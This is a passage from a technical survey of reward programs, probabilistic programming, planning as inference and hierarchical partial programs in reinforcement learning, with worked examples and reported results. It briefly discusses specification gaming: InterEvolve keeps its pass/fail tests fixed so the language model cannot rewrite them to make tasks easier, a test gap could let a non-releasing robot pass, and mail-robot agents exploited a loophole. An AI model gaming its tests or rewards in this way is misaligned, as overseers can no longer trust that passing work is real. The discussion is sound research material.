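In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the whole program. They give it expert demonstrations and examples of random behavior, and ask for Python code that scores the expert's states higher. The model revises the code after seeing states that the code scored wrongly. As with Zhou and Li's sketches, the code cannot be improved with gradients, so the method keeps the programs that best separate the two kinds of states and asks the model for variations on them.

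With eight demonstrations per task, the resulting rewards perfectly separated expert states from the others on all 20 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions in simple language. On a task with two doors to open, agents trained on these rewards always succeeded, compared with 37% for GAIL with 2,000 demonstrations. But on a task about opening a matching door, they succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward, even though the learned reward separated the states perfectly. Sapora and colleagues also found that the approach worked poorly when states consisted of many numbers. Their programs score one state at a time, so unlike Zhou and Li's, they cannot count how often the agent has dropped a key.

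*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, October 2026), a system for humanoid robots, evaluates reward programs by the behavior they produce. It divides each program into stages, each with a reward and a condition for moving on. A language model edits the stages, and a numerical optimizer tunes the constants, which play the same role as Zhou and Li's holes. Separate pass/fail tests determine whether the robot did the task. These tests stay fixed during the search, so the model cannot make the task easier by rewriting them.

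One of the finished programs, for the task of placing a box on a table, has seven constants. Its first stage rewards holding the box high and moving it toward the target, with a small penalty for speed. The reward for height counts only while a hand is near the box, because height alone would favor states in which the box is flying through the air. The first stage ends when the box is within about 0.2 meters of the target, and the second rewards letting go and keeping still.

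Training a new policy for each version of a program would take too long, so InterEvolve uses one pretrained controller for all of them. For each stage, InterEvolve applies the reward to about 50,000 stored states and averages their encodings, weighting high-reward states much more heavily. The controller takes this average as its instruction. Testing a program then requires only simulated runs. Each proposal gets 192 runs while the optimizer tunes its constants, and the best candidate gets another 192. That candidate replaces the current program only if it improves on it by more than the random variation between tests.

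Xu and colleagues tested the system on eight kinds of task, such as carrying a box, tipping it onto another side and kicking it to a mark:

| Program | Success before tuning | Success after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| First version by the language model | 32.2% | 34.6% |
| Revised over four rounds | – | 86.5% |

Tuning the constants of a fixed program helped only a little. The tuned human-written program pushed a box to a mark in 97% of runs but never succeeded on five of the other tasks, because its structure was wrong for them and no constants could correct that. Yet when Xu and colleagues removed tuning from the full search, success fell from 86.5% to 51.6%. A good structure with bad constants can perform as badly as a bad structure, so the search has to tune each program before judging it. Limiting programs to a single stage lowered success even more,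 to 44.7%.

These results suggest that fitting values is most useful when the designer already has the right stages, as Zhou and Li did after designing a separate sketch for each maze. Their approach might not fail in the same way, though, because InterEvolve tunes constants to pass tests and uses no demonstrations of the new task.

The fixed tests can also have gaps. In the table task, the hand must finish more than 0.35 meters from the box, and this is the only measurement that distinguishes placing the box from holding it in position. If the designer left it out, a robot that never let go of the box would pass. InterEvolve also cannot produce movements that its controller never learned. Kicking, which is rare in the training data, succeeded in only 59% of runs.

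The finished programs transferred less well than the MiniGrid ones. Xu and colleagues developed them with a large box, then tested them on three other objects the controller had seen in training. The average success rate fell to between 36% and 59%, and rose to between 79% and 89% after they adapted the programs by hand.

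## Probabilistic programs as task definitions

Zhou and Li turned a reward program into a distribution over trajectories so that they could fit the program's holes. An agent can also use such a distribution to choose its actions. A probabilistic program defines the distribution by describing the agent's choices, the world's responses and the test for success together.

### Conditioning on a goal

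A probabilistic program is a program that makes random draws and can be conditioned on observations. Suppose shelf A has a parcel on 70% of days. A camera reports a parcel on 90% of the days when there is one and on 20% of the days when there isn't:

```
stocked = flip(0.7)
seen = flip(0.9) if stocked else flip(0.2)
condition(seen)
return stocked
```

Here flip(p) is true with probability p, and the "condition" line discards every run in which the camera reports nothing. Of 1,000 runs, about 690 remain, and the shelf is stocked in 630 of them, so the answer is 630/690 ≈ 91%. Running the program many times and discarding the runs that fail the condition is the simplest inference method. Languages such as WebPPL and Anglican provide faster general-purpose methods, so the user only has to write the model.

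The condition can also be a goal:

```
shelf = uniform_draw(A, B)
delivered = simulate(shelf)
condition(delivered)
return shelf
```

This is planning as inference, which means choosing actions by conditioning a probabilistic model on success. In a longer task, the program draws an action at every step, and the policy is the distribution over actions given the current state and eventual success. The "simulate" line stands for a full model of the warehouse, which a scenario program would describe.

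In the earlier diamond graph, the delivery robot succeeded with probability 0.72 through shelf A and 0.475 through shelf B. When conditioned on success, the program returns A with probability 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.475) ≈ 0.60. The resulting distribution ranks the shelves correctly, but a robot that draws its shelf from it delivers on 62% of runs, while one that always goes to A delivers on 72%.

*Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (Toussaint and Storkey, 2006) computes optimal policies with expectation maximization, which alternates between inferring what happens in successful runs and adjusting the policy to match. For a single choice, this means using each round's answer as the starting distribution for the next. The probability of choosing A rises from 50% to 60%, then to 70%, and passes 98% after ten rounds.

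### From success to reward

Many tasks have better and worse outcomes instead of a pass or a fail. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2017), an online textbook with runnable WebPPL code, handles these by replacing `condition` with `factor`. The statement `factor(x)` adds x to the log-probability of a run, which multiplies the run's weight by eˣ. If a program calls it with the reward at every step, a run with return G gets weight e^G. The user can multiply the rewards by a constant α. At α = 0 the choice is random, and a larger α favors high-return runs more strongly.

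*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), a widely used tutorial, describes the same weighting in terms of probabilities. Each step has a yes-or-no variable for whether it was "optimal", which is true with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. The planner conditions on all of these variables being true. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest possible reward from each step's reward ensures this without changing the answer.

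The calculation works backward from the last step and finds, for each state, the probability that the rest of the trajectory is optimal. If every action has one possible result, the trajectory with the highest return is also the most probable. The resulting policy maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of its choices, a measure of how spread out they are. This objective is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

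### The optimism error

The method goes wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action pays 1, and a risky one pays 3 or −3 with equal chance, for an average of 0:

```
action = uniform_draw(safe, risky)
reward = simulate(action)
factor(reward)
return action
```

Every run with the safe action has weight e¹ ≈ 2.72. Half of the risky runs have weight e³ ≈ 20.09 and the other half e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, for an average of 10.07. The two actions start out equally likely, so

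P(risky) = 10.07 / (10.07 + 2.72) ≈ 0.79

The program favors the action with the lower expected reward. In the weighted distribution, the risky action pays off 99.75% of the time, even though the real odds are even. Conditioning has changed the odds of the gamble as well as the choice of action. This would be sound reasoning about the past, since someone who came home with a large sum probably gambled and won, but an agent planning ahead can choose only its action.

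Levine attributes the error to assuming that the agent has some control over the environment's probabilities and is penalized for moving them from their true values. In this example, raising the probability of the better outcome from 50% to 99.75% increases the risky action's expected reward to 2.99 but incurs a penalty of 0.68. The risky action therefore appears to be worth 2.31, which is more than the safe one.

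Raising α to make the agent more decisive makes the error worse. At α = 2, the program picks the risky action with probability 0.96. When α is below about 0.24, the program favors the safe action, but only barely, picking it with probability 0.51 at α = 0.2.

The exponential causes the problem. In a pass/fail task, every run has weight 1 or 0, so an action's average weight is its probability of success. This is why the program for the two shelves ranked them correctly.

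### Holding the environment fixed

Levine's remedy uses variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. Here the family contains only distributions in which the environment keeps its true probabilities, so the policy is the only thing that can change. If q is the probability of the safe action, the quantity to maximize is the expected reward plus the entropy:

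q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 − q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives log(q / (1 − q)) = 1, so q / (1 − q) = e and

q = e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73

The risky action now has weight e⁰ = 1, based on its average reward, and the safe action has weight e. Raising α now increases the probability of the safe action, to 0.88 at α = 2 and 0.99 at α = 5.

Evans and colleagues get the same effect by computing the expected utility in an inner inference and passing it to "factor". In their example, a diner chooses between an Italian and a French restaurant. A bad meal has a utility of −10, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The expected utilities are 3.2 and 5.3, so the diner picks the French restaurant with probability 0.89. If the program passed the utility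 of a single sampled meal to "factor", the occasional spectacular meal would dominate, and the diner would pick the Italian restaurant with probability 0.62.

Tolpin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning*, build the correction into the language. Their construct conditions a program on a whole distribution D of outcomes instead of on one outcome y. The weight of a choice x is

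p(y ~ D | x) = exp(Σ D(y) log p(y | x))

where the sum runs over all outcomes. This is a geometric mean of the separate weights, while naive conditioning takes the ordinary mean. For the risky action, the geometric mean of e³ and e⁻³ is 1, which again gives the safe action a probability of 0.73.

An inference algorithm can estimate the sum from a few sampled outcomes. The estimate of the logarithm is right on average, but its exponential is too high on average, so Tolpin and colleagues adjust for the bias. Without an adjustment, a program that used one sampled outcome per run would be performing naive conditioning.

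Averaging logarithms creates a problem for pass/fail tasks, because a failed run has weight 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Any action that could fail would be ruled out, so the user has to give failure a finite score, which is again a number that the task doesn't specify. If a delivery is worth 5 points and a failure 0, the shelves get weights e^3.6 and e^2.375, and the robot picks shelf A with probability 0.77.

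### Searching over the parameters of a program

Another remedy is to write the policy as a program with unknown parameters and improve those parameters directly. *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the Canadian traveler problem. A traveler crosses a road network in which bad weather has closed some roads, and discovers a closure only on reaching a junction next to it. The program fixes the general strategy, which is to follow a road as far as possible and back up at dead ends. Its unknown parameters determine how strongly the traveler prefers each road.

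The user labels these preferences as policy parameters. In each round, the algorithm draws values for them, runs the program 1,000 times, and shifts their distribution toward values that earned high rewards. Because different runs visit different junctions and so use different parameters, the algorithm updates each parameter from only the runs in which it appeared.

The update is a version of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It scores a run by its reward rather than the exponential of its reward, which avoids the optimism error. Van de Meent and colleagues describe maximizing the expected reward and maximizing the expected exponential as equivalent, but they show only that the update follows the gradient of the expected reward. The two objectives favor different actions in the gamble, where always taking the risky action gives a higher expected exponential (10.07 against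 2.72) but a lower expected reward.

On networks of 20 and 50 junctions, the learned policies eventually traveled about as far on average as a near-optimal heuristic that assumes all unseen roads are open. Van de Meent and colleagues also tested a one-player version of the game Guess Who? with 24 faces and 19 possible questions, in which answers are correct 90% of the time. Their policy outperformed both asking random questions and a rule that picks the question with the most immediate value.

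The game shows why the structure of the program matters. Five yes-or-no questions can produce about 38⁵ ≈ 79 million histories, too many to list in a table. The program keeps track of how likely each face is and learns one weight for each pair of question and face, or 456 in all. Tolpin and colleagues object that this approach requires specially marked programs and its own inference method, although probabilistic programming is meant to separate models from algorithms.

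### What kind of inference planning is

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have used "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Their results can differ when an agent can react to what it sees. Suppose the delivery robot can drive to a junction where a pallet blocks one of two aisles, each with probability 0.5. It sees the pallet on arrival and can take the other aisle, so it always gets through. It can instead take a detour by elevator, which succeeds in 70% of runs. The elevator comes early in 35% of runs and late but still in time in another 35%.

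| Kind of inference | Later actions | Random outcomes | Value of junction | Value of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Averaged, as if random | Averaged | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | Best fixed sequence | Best single outcome | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Marginal MAP | Best fixed sequence | Averaged | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Planning | Best reaction to each state | Averaged | 1.00 | 0.70 |

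Only the last method gives the junction its true value. MAP also ranks the junction higher, but only because it misses one of the two ways the detour can succeed. When nothing is random, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all give the same value. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues classify Levine's treatment of ordinary planning as MAP inference. They regard Toussaint and Storkey's method as exact, but would call it learning instead of inference because it changes the model's parameters.

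In a test environment much like the junction, an agent can accept a penalty to reduce its need to react later. A planner based on marginal MAP accepted the penalty and earned 0.33. It replanned at every step, so it could have reacted, but each plan assumed a fixed sequence of actions. Planning inference avoided the penalty by planning to react later, and earned 1.

Planning inference can still be optimistic because it maximizes the expected exponential of λ times the return, where λ is a risk parameter. With λ = 1, it would choose the gamble every time. As λ approaches zero, maximizing this objective becomes equivalent to maximizing the ordinary expected return.

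Exact planning inference is impractical when the state has many separate variables, so Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues developed an approximation called value belief propagation. On 5,000 small random problems, it beat exact versions of the other kinds of inference when outcomes were very random, but exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when outcomes were nearly certain. On six sets of problems from a 2011 planning competition, it had a clear advantage over the marginal MAP planner on the two sets with substantial randomness and was competitive on the other four.

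### Agents that reason about each other

A probabilistic program can run inference on another program, so it can describe an agent that predicts what other agents will do. In a standard example, Alice and Bob want to meet but cannot communicate, and each normally goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. A program for Alice draws a bar for each of them and conditions on the two being the same. She then goes to the first bar with probability

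0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.60

If she assumes that Bob reasons the same way, the probability rises to 0.65. It takes 14 levels of such reasoning to reach 95%.

*Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021) calls this irrational, because if Alice wants to meet Bob and he is more likely to be at the first bar, she should always go there. Tolpin and Dobkin argue that the program is wrong to treat Bob's future choice as something Alice already knows, and wrong to state her taste in bars as a probability but her wish to meet Bob as a certainty. They propose stating both preferences as probabilities and using stochastic conditioning.

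The disagreement is partly about purpose. Evans and colleagues, whose book includes a version of this example, want to infer people's preferences from their choices, so they need a model of people who don't always choose the best option. They also acknowledge that random noise is a poor model of systematic mistakes, such as those of a smoker who keeps trying to quit.

*Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) applies nested programs to a chase through a map of Bremen. The chaser doesn't know the runner's location or destination. The chaser's program samples a route, then calls the runner's program, which samples a route for the runner and calls a simple model of the chaser. The chaser's weight grows exponentially with the time the runner is in view, and the runner's weight shrinks in the same way.

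At every time step, the program samples L runner routes for each of K chaser routes. If K and L are both 100, a 20-step chase involves sampling 200,000 runner routes, each of which requires a path planner. If every level drew 100 samples for each sample at the level above, three levels would require a million samples per time step and four would require 100 million.

Seaman and colleagues reduce the computation by weighting individual pairs of routes, without first averaging the reward over the runner's possible routes. Tolpin and Dobkin argue that this brings back the optimism error, because the chaser plans as if the runner's route were known. In their simplified version, Alice wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the first bar 55% of the time. Under this method, she chooses the second bar 55% of the time and expects always to avoid him. But she would avoid him on only 50.5% of evenings, compared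 with 55% if she always went to the second bar.

### Decisions under hidden state

Probabilistic programs have the clearest advantage over the task languages in earlier sections when some information is hidden. They can calculate how likely a predicate is to be true and act on the result, whereas a SPECTRL predicate has to be true or false in the current state.

Gürtler and Kaminski designed the language pBLIMP for this purpose in *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025). One of their programs treats a patient who is initially sick with probability 0.9. Each dose of medicine has a 25% chance of curing the disease and is followed by a test that is 95% accurate. The program continues treatment while the probability that the patient is sick is above a threshold q. One dose lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.675, and a negative test then lowers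 it to about 0.099, so with q = 0.1 the patient can go home. A positive test instead raises it to about 0.975, and treatment continues.

Programs in most probabilistic languages condition on one given test result, whereas pBLIMP programs follow every possible result. The language also allows loops with no fixed limit, so treatment can last as long as necessary. Gürtler and Kaminski use a calculus of expected values to prove that the probability of discharging a sick patient never exceeds q.

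Their language separates variables that the program can read from those it cannot. In their example, Bob has to guess the result of a hidden coin toss. Without the separation, a program could include "if coin is heads, guess heads" and be right every time. A pBLIMP program can act on a hidden variable only by using the variable's estimated probability or an explicit observation. This rule prevents a policy from using hidden facts about the present, much as Levine's remedy prevents it from choosing the outcome of future random events.

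### Long horizons and rare success

Inference becomes much harder as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent takes the earlier gamble 20 times in a row, and the program weights each run by the exponential of its total reward. About 95% of the total weight comes from runs in which all 20 gambles succeed, which happens about once in a million runs. A sample of 10,000 runs has only about a 1% chance of including one, so the estimate will usually be far too low.

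Working backward through the states, as Levine does, avoids sampling whole trajectories but requires a value for every state. A warehouse described by 40 yes-or-no facts has 2⁴⁰ states, or about a trillion. Value belief propagation works with small groups of related facts instead. The amount of computation it needs depends mainly on how many facts directly influence each other, but it may fail to converge.

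Rare success is a problem even when the task is short. In the first delivery example, random driving completed the task in one run out of 10,000. A method that discards failed runs would need about a million runs to collect 100 successes. Policy search would also struggle, because about nine out of ten batches of 1,000 runs would contain no success and so give no information about how to change the parameters. If the delivery were split into two sub-tasks, as DIRL does, each would succeed in about ten of every 1,000 random runs. This would help much more than a better inference method that still had to find whole successful runs by chance.

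## Partial programs that leave choices to the learner

Splitting a task into parts or ruling out plainly useless behavior makes success less rare. A partial program rules out useless behavior by fixing some of what the agent does and leaving other decisions open for learning or planning. The places where it leaves decisions open are called choice points. The reward still comes from the environment, so a partial program restricts how the agent may act but doesn't define success.

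### The delivery robot's program

A partial program for the delivery robot might look like this:

```
def deliver():
    shelf = choose(A, B)
    navigate(shelf)
    pick_up()
    navigate(dock)
    put_down()

def navigate(target):
    while position != target:
        move(choose(moves_off_walkway()))
```

Each "choose" is a choice point. The learner decides which shelf to visit and which way to move at each step, while the program fixes the order of the job. The function `moves_off_walkway()` lists only the moves that do not lead into the walkway. The robot therefore obeys the rule from its first training run, except when its wheels slip, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight w. The program also replaces the "carrying" bit, because a robot that is running the second call to "navigate" must already have been to a shelf.

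The program does not fix a faulty reward. During the call `navigate(A)`, the loop allows any safe move until the robot reaches shelf A. If the robot still gets a reward for reaching the dock without a parcel, it can drive there instead.

### Hierarchies of abstract machines

In 1997, Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, introduced a language in which partial programs are finite automata that can call each other. A hierarchy of abstract machines, or HAM, has four kinds of machine state:

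- An action state performs an action in the environment.
- A call state runs another machine as a subroutine.
- A choice state leaves open which machine state comes next.
- A stop state ends the machine and returns control to its caller.

After an action or a call, the next machine state depends on the current one and on features of the environment, possibly with some randomness. A simple machine might repeatedly choose right or down. On a 10×10 grid with four possible moves, this reduces the number of deterministic policies from 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). The restriction helps if the goal is in the bottom right corner, but makes the task impossible if the goal is above the starting point.

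To find the best way to fill in the choices, Parr and Russell combine the machines H with the environment M into a new decision process, H∘M. Each state of H∘M pairs a machine state with an environment state. If the machine is in an action state, the agent has only one option, and both parts of the pair can change. If the machine is in a choice state, the agent picks the next machine state and the environment stays as it is. All reward comes from actions in the environment. Parr and Russell prove that an optimal policy for H∘M gives the best policy for M among those the machines allow.

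H∘M can have more states than M, but the agent has nothing to decide in most of them. Parr and Russell therefore remove every state except the choice points. A single decision can then cover many steps, so the result is a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can take different amounts of time. If the delivery robot follows aisles by a fixed rule and chooses a direction only at junctions, a warehouse with 400 floor squares and 12 junctions has only 12 navigation choice points for each destination.

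Their learning algorithm, HAMQ-learning, doesn't need to build this smaller process. The agent remembers its last choice point (s, m) and the choice a it made there. It also keeps track of the discounted reward R it has collected since then and the accumulated discount Γ, which is γⁿ after n steps. On reaching the next choice point (s′, m′), it updates its estimate of the earlier choice:

Q([s, m], a) ← Q([s, m], a) + α[R + ΓV([s′, m′]) − Q([s, m], a)]

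Here α is the learning rate and V is the highest Q-value at the new choice point. Suppose the robot leaves a junction, drives three steps with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, and reaches another junction where V = 5. Then R = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and Γ = 0.729, so the update target is −2.71 + 0.729 × 5 ≈ 0.94. With suitable exploration and learning rates, the learner converges to the best choices that the machines allow.

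Parr and Russell tested the method on a grid of about 3,600 states, with hallways and obstacles. Each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went sideways. Their machines had three levels. The top level chose a direction at each intersection or corner, the middle level chose one of four strategies for getting around an obstacle, and the bottom level carried out the strategy. Two of the strategies followed walls, which fails at some concave obstacles. The other two backed away first, which always works but can waste time.

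With a known model of the grid, a standard planning algorithm took 4,544 seconds to solve the original problem. Constructing the reduced problem took 866 seconds, and solving it took another 185. The difference was larger for learning, with ordinary Q-learning needing 9 million steps to perform as well as HAMQ-learning did after 270,000. After 20 million steps, Q-learning still performed worse than HAMQ-learning. Parr and Russell acknowledge that the speedup reflects the knowledge they put into the machines.

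### From machines to a programming language

Simple automata are tedious to write. A routine for crossing a room needs a separate machine for each direction, and a rule such as "clean the camera lens whenever it gets dirty" has to appear after every state of every machine. Andre and Russell, in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2000), added four constructs from ordinary programming:

- Parameters let one routine handle every direction or destination.
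- Interrupts pause a routine, for example to clean the lens, and then resume it.
- Aborts end a routine early, for example when the battery is low.
- Memory variables store information for later use.

The test environment was a simulated building with 38,400 states, where a robot delivered mail and could earn extra rewards by patrolling four locations. The program needed 9 machines, compared with 63 in the original language. The agent had to learn 15,800 values, compared with 307,200 for ordinary Q-learning, and it learned far faster. An equivalent program in the original language would have produced the same speedup, so the new constructs mainly save the programmer work.

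Andre and Russell wrote the program assuming that the robot should patrol whenever it had no mail to deliver, but the reward favored waiting in the mail room. To their surprise, the agents learned to wait by staying in the mail room during calls to "Nav", the routine for traveling to a given place. The delivery robot's "navigate" loop has the same loophole, although in this case it led to the best behavior. When Andre and Russell changed the program to prevent waiting, the agents patrolled as intended and earned less reward.

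They then built these constructs into Lisp, a general-purpose programming language, which added recursion and complex data structures. In the resulting language, ALisp, a partial program is a Lisp program with some choices left open. *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2002) showed how an ALisp agent can ignore irrelevant parts of the state and still learn the best policy that its program allows.

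### Splitting a value into three parts

The standard example is a taxi on a grid. Marthi, Russell and Andre's *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* uses an ALisp program whose main loop calls "serve" until the run ends. "Serve" chooses a waiting passenger, then calls "get-pass" to collect them and "put-pass" to deliver them. Both "get-pass" and "put-pass" call "nav", which chooses a compass direction at each step until the taxi arrives.

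A choice in this program depends on a joint state ω, which consists of the environment's state and the program's own state, including its current line, its memory and its unfinished subroutine calls. ALisp splits the value of a choice u into three parts:

Q(ω, u) = Q_r(ω, u) + Q_c(ω, u) + Q_e(ω, u)

- Q_r is the expected reward while u is in progress.
- Q_c is the expected reward from the end of u to the end of the current subroutine.
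- Q_e is the expected reward after the subroutine ends.

Suppose each action costs 1 and a delivery pays 20. The taxi is three squares east of its passenger, whose destination is five squares from the pick-up point, and the run ends after this delivery. After "nav" ends, the taxi has to pick up the passenger, drive five squares and drop the passenger off, for a total of −1 − 5 − 1 + 20 = 13. The choice between west and east then looks like this:

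| Direction | Q_r | Q_c | Q_e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | −1 | −2 | 13 | 10 |
| East | −1 | −4 | 13 | 8 |

Q_e is the same in both rows because "nav" always ends with the taxi at the passenger's location and everything else unchanged, so the agent can ignore it when choosing. Q_r is constant, and Q_c depends only on the taxi's position and target, so the passenger's destination is irrelevant until the taxi has picked the passenger up.

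A partial program can make the learning problem much smaller. The original taxi problem, from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), has 25 squares, four stops and 500 states. With six actions, an ordinary Q-table has 3,000 entries. Navigation needs only 25 × 4 × 4 = 400 values, one for each combination of position, target and direction, and the taxi can use the same values for pick-ups and drop-offs.

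Q_e matters whenever a choice affects the state in which the subroutine ends. For instance, if the taxi uses fuel, its route determines how much is left. The choice of passenger also determines where the taxi will be when it looks for its next one. Q_e is hard to learn because it covers all future rewards and so can depend on nearly every variable in the environment.

Marthi and colleagues' algorithm calculates Q_e instead of learning it directly. It learns how likely each choice is to lead to each possible end state of the subroutine, gets the values of those states from the calling routine, and averages them, weighted by those probabilities. The agent has to consider only variables that the subroutine can affect and that matter to later rewards. For example, suppose a taxi pays a toll on every trip when traffic is heavy, but its choice of passenger doesn't affect traffic. Future tolls then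 reduce the value of choosing each passenger by the same amount, so the agent can ignore them when choosing.

In an experiment with ten possible traffic levels, this simplification let the agent learn as quickly as it did in the version without traffic. The agent otherwise had trouble learning to choose passengers reliably. When traffic changed at every time step, the choice of passenger did affect traffic, because a longer trip gave it more time to change. Marthi and colleagues handled this by separately learning how long trips take and how traffic changes over time, which again made learning much faster.

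### Hierarchical and recursive optimality

A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that follows the partial program has a higher expected return. It is recursively optimal if each subroutine's policy is the best one for that subroutine's own objective, given the policies of the subroutines it calls. Recursive optimality ignores what happens after a subroutine ends, which amounts to leaving out Q_e.

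The two can differ when the taxi chooses between passengers. In this example, each step costs 1:

| Passenger | Fare | Steps | Reward within "serve" | Expected reward afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to a remote corner | 20 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Going to the center | 15 | 8 | 7 | 36 | 43 |

A recursively optimal policy takes the passenger to the corner because 10 is more than 7. A hierarchically optimal policy takes the passenger to the center because the better position for the next trip also counts. Marthi and colleagues saw the recursively optimal policy's error in a 6×6 grid with two passengers, where a learner without Q_e served generous passengers going to remote places slightly too often.

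The loss can be much larger, as when DIRL's shelf policy stops in the tight corner beside the walkway. ROSAC gives a policy credit for stopping in a good place, which serves the same purpose as Q_e.

Dietterich's MAXQ method aims only for recursive optimality. The programmer defines each sub-task by a test for when it ends and, if needed, an extra reward for ending in certain states. The value of a choice then has only two parts, corresponding to Q_r and Q_c, which makes it easier to ignore irrelevant state and reuse what the agent has learned. This simplification loses nothing if a sub-task can end in only one state. Otherwise, the programmer has to guess how good each end state is for the rest of the task.

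### DTGolog

DTGolog fills in a partial program by planning instead of learning. Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues built it on Golog, a logic-based robot programming language, and described it in *Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus* (2000). The user writes a partial program and a logical model of the environment.

The model uses the situation calculus, in which a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. Facts that can change, such as the robot's location, are called fluents. Axioms specify what is true at the start, when each action is possible and how each fluent changes. For the delivery robot, one axiom would be that the robot is carrying a parcel after an action if and only if either the action was a successful pick-up, or the robot was already carrying a parcel and the action was not a put-down.

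For an action with an uncertain result, the user lists the possible outcomes, their probabilities and a test the robot can use to find out which one occurred. A trip between offices might succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise end in the hallway. Further axioms define the rewards.

The interpreter works through the program up to a maximum number of steps and calculates the value of each possible continuation:

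- For an action with a certain result, it adds the reward to the value of the rest of the program.
- For an action with an uncertain result, it averages over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- At a choice point, it evaluates every option and keeps the best.
- If an action is impossible or a required condition is false, that branch stops and counts as a failure to complete the program.

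The interpreter averages over chance outcomes and maximizes only over the robot's choices, so it avoids the optimism error of naive planning as inference. It outputs a complete policy with instructions for checking the result of each uncertain action and responding to it.

The interpreter also calculates the probability that the policy completes the program. It never ranks a policy with no chance of completion above one with some chance, but otherwise it compares only expected rewards. It can therefore choose a policy that completes the program 10% of the time over one that completes it 90% of the time, if the first has a higher expected reward.

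Boutilier and colleagues used DTGolog to control a real robot that delivered mail in an office building. Their program left only the order of deliveries open. It repeatedly chose a person with mail whom the robot had not yet tried, then ran a fixed delivery routine. Recipients had different priorities and deadlines, and might be out when the robot arrived.

| People | Planning time | Probability of completing the program |
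|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 1 second | 0.94 |
| 4 | About 9 seconds | 0.93 |
| 5 | About 6 minutes | 0.88 |

Without the program, the interpreter could search only seven steps ahead in about a minute, which was barely enough to serve one person. The five-person task took about 30 steps and had more than 2.7 billion states. The program made this task solvable, but adding the fifth person multiplied planning time by 40. If a sixth person did the same, planning would take about four hours.

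The robot could adapt without a new program. When Boutilier and colleagues lowered the probability that a high-priority recipient was in the office, the interpreter scheduled a lower-priority delivery first.

This interpreter plans the entire program before the robot moves. In *An On-line Decision-Theoretic Golog Interpreter*, Soutchanski points out that this wastes effort when a program consists of two independent parts, and that it fails when a later decision depends on a sensor reading whose possible values are unknown. Soutchanski's interpreter plans, performs one action, checks the result and plans again. The programmer can also mark a part of the program that the interpreter should plan without considering what follows. This saves time but brings back the handover problem if the marked part affects what comes later.

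Later researchers tried larger problems. *Decision Making in Uncertain Real-World Domains Using DT-Golog* (Soutchanski, Pham and Mylopoulos, 2006) used the online interpreter to compare designs for dispatching ambulances in London. Each design combined a partial program with a reward function, and a simulator estimated the design's probability of meeting the service's goal. The logical model described the problem without listing its states or actions. Pham's thesis on the same project, *Applying DTGolog to Large-scale Domains* (2006), also describes connecting DTGolog to Sony's robot dog, AIBO, and testing it in a small maze.

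### What a program can rule out

A partial program makes a problem easier by excluding policies, and the best policy may be among those excluded. The office robot's program required it to serve one person at a time. If two offices are next to each other and 20 steps from the mail room, two separate round trips take 80 steps, while a single trip to both takes about 41. The program did not allow the single trip, so the interpreter could not find it. Boutilier and colleagues argue that such a restriction can still be worthwhile if the restricted policy is good enough and the full problem is too large to solve.

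Hierarchical optimality doesn't protect against this loss, because it only guarantees the best policy that the partial program permits. The calculated value of that policy is correct, but it doesn't show how much better an excluded policy might be. Parr and Russell could make this comparison because their original problem had only 3,600 states, few enough to solve without the program's restrictions. A designer usually can't do this for a problem with billions of states.

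Adding choice points reduces the risk of excluding the best behavior but enlarges the search. A program that allows any action at any time excludes nothing, but it also gives the learner no help. Andre and Russell suggest repeatedly training an agent, looking at what it learned and adjusting the program. Adjusting it takes judgment, because in their mail robot example the behavior that looked like a mistake was actually the best one.

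Dietterich proposes letting the trained agent reconsider its choice of subroutine at every step instead of waiting for the current subroutine to finish. A taxi on its way to one passenger could then switch to another. This can improve on the policy that follows the program, but the agent has to learn values for many more states, including those in the middle of a subroutine.

### Later work

Later work on abstract machines tried to make them faster to train and easier to write. After the delivery program chooses a shelf, it reaches the first choice in "navigate" without moving the robot. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* (Bai and Russell, 2017) presents an algorithm that automatically finds such transitions between choices and uses them to speed up learning.

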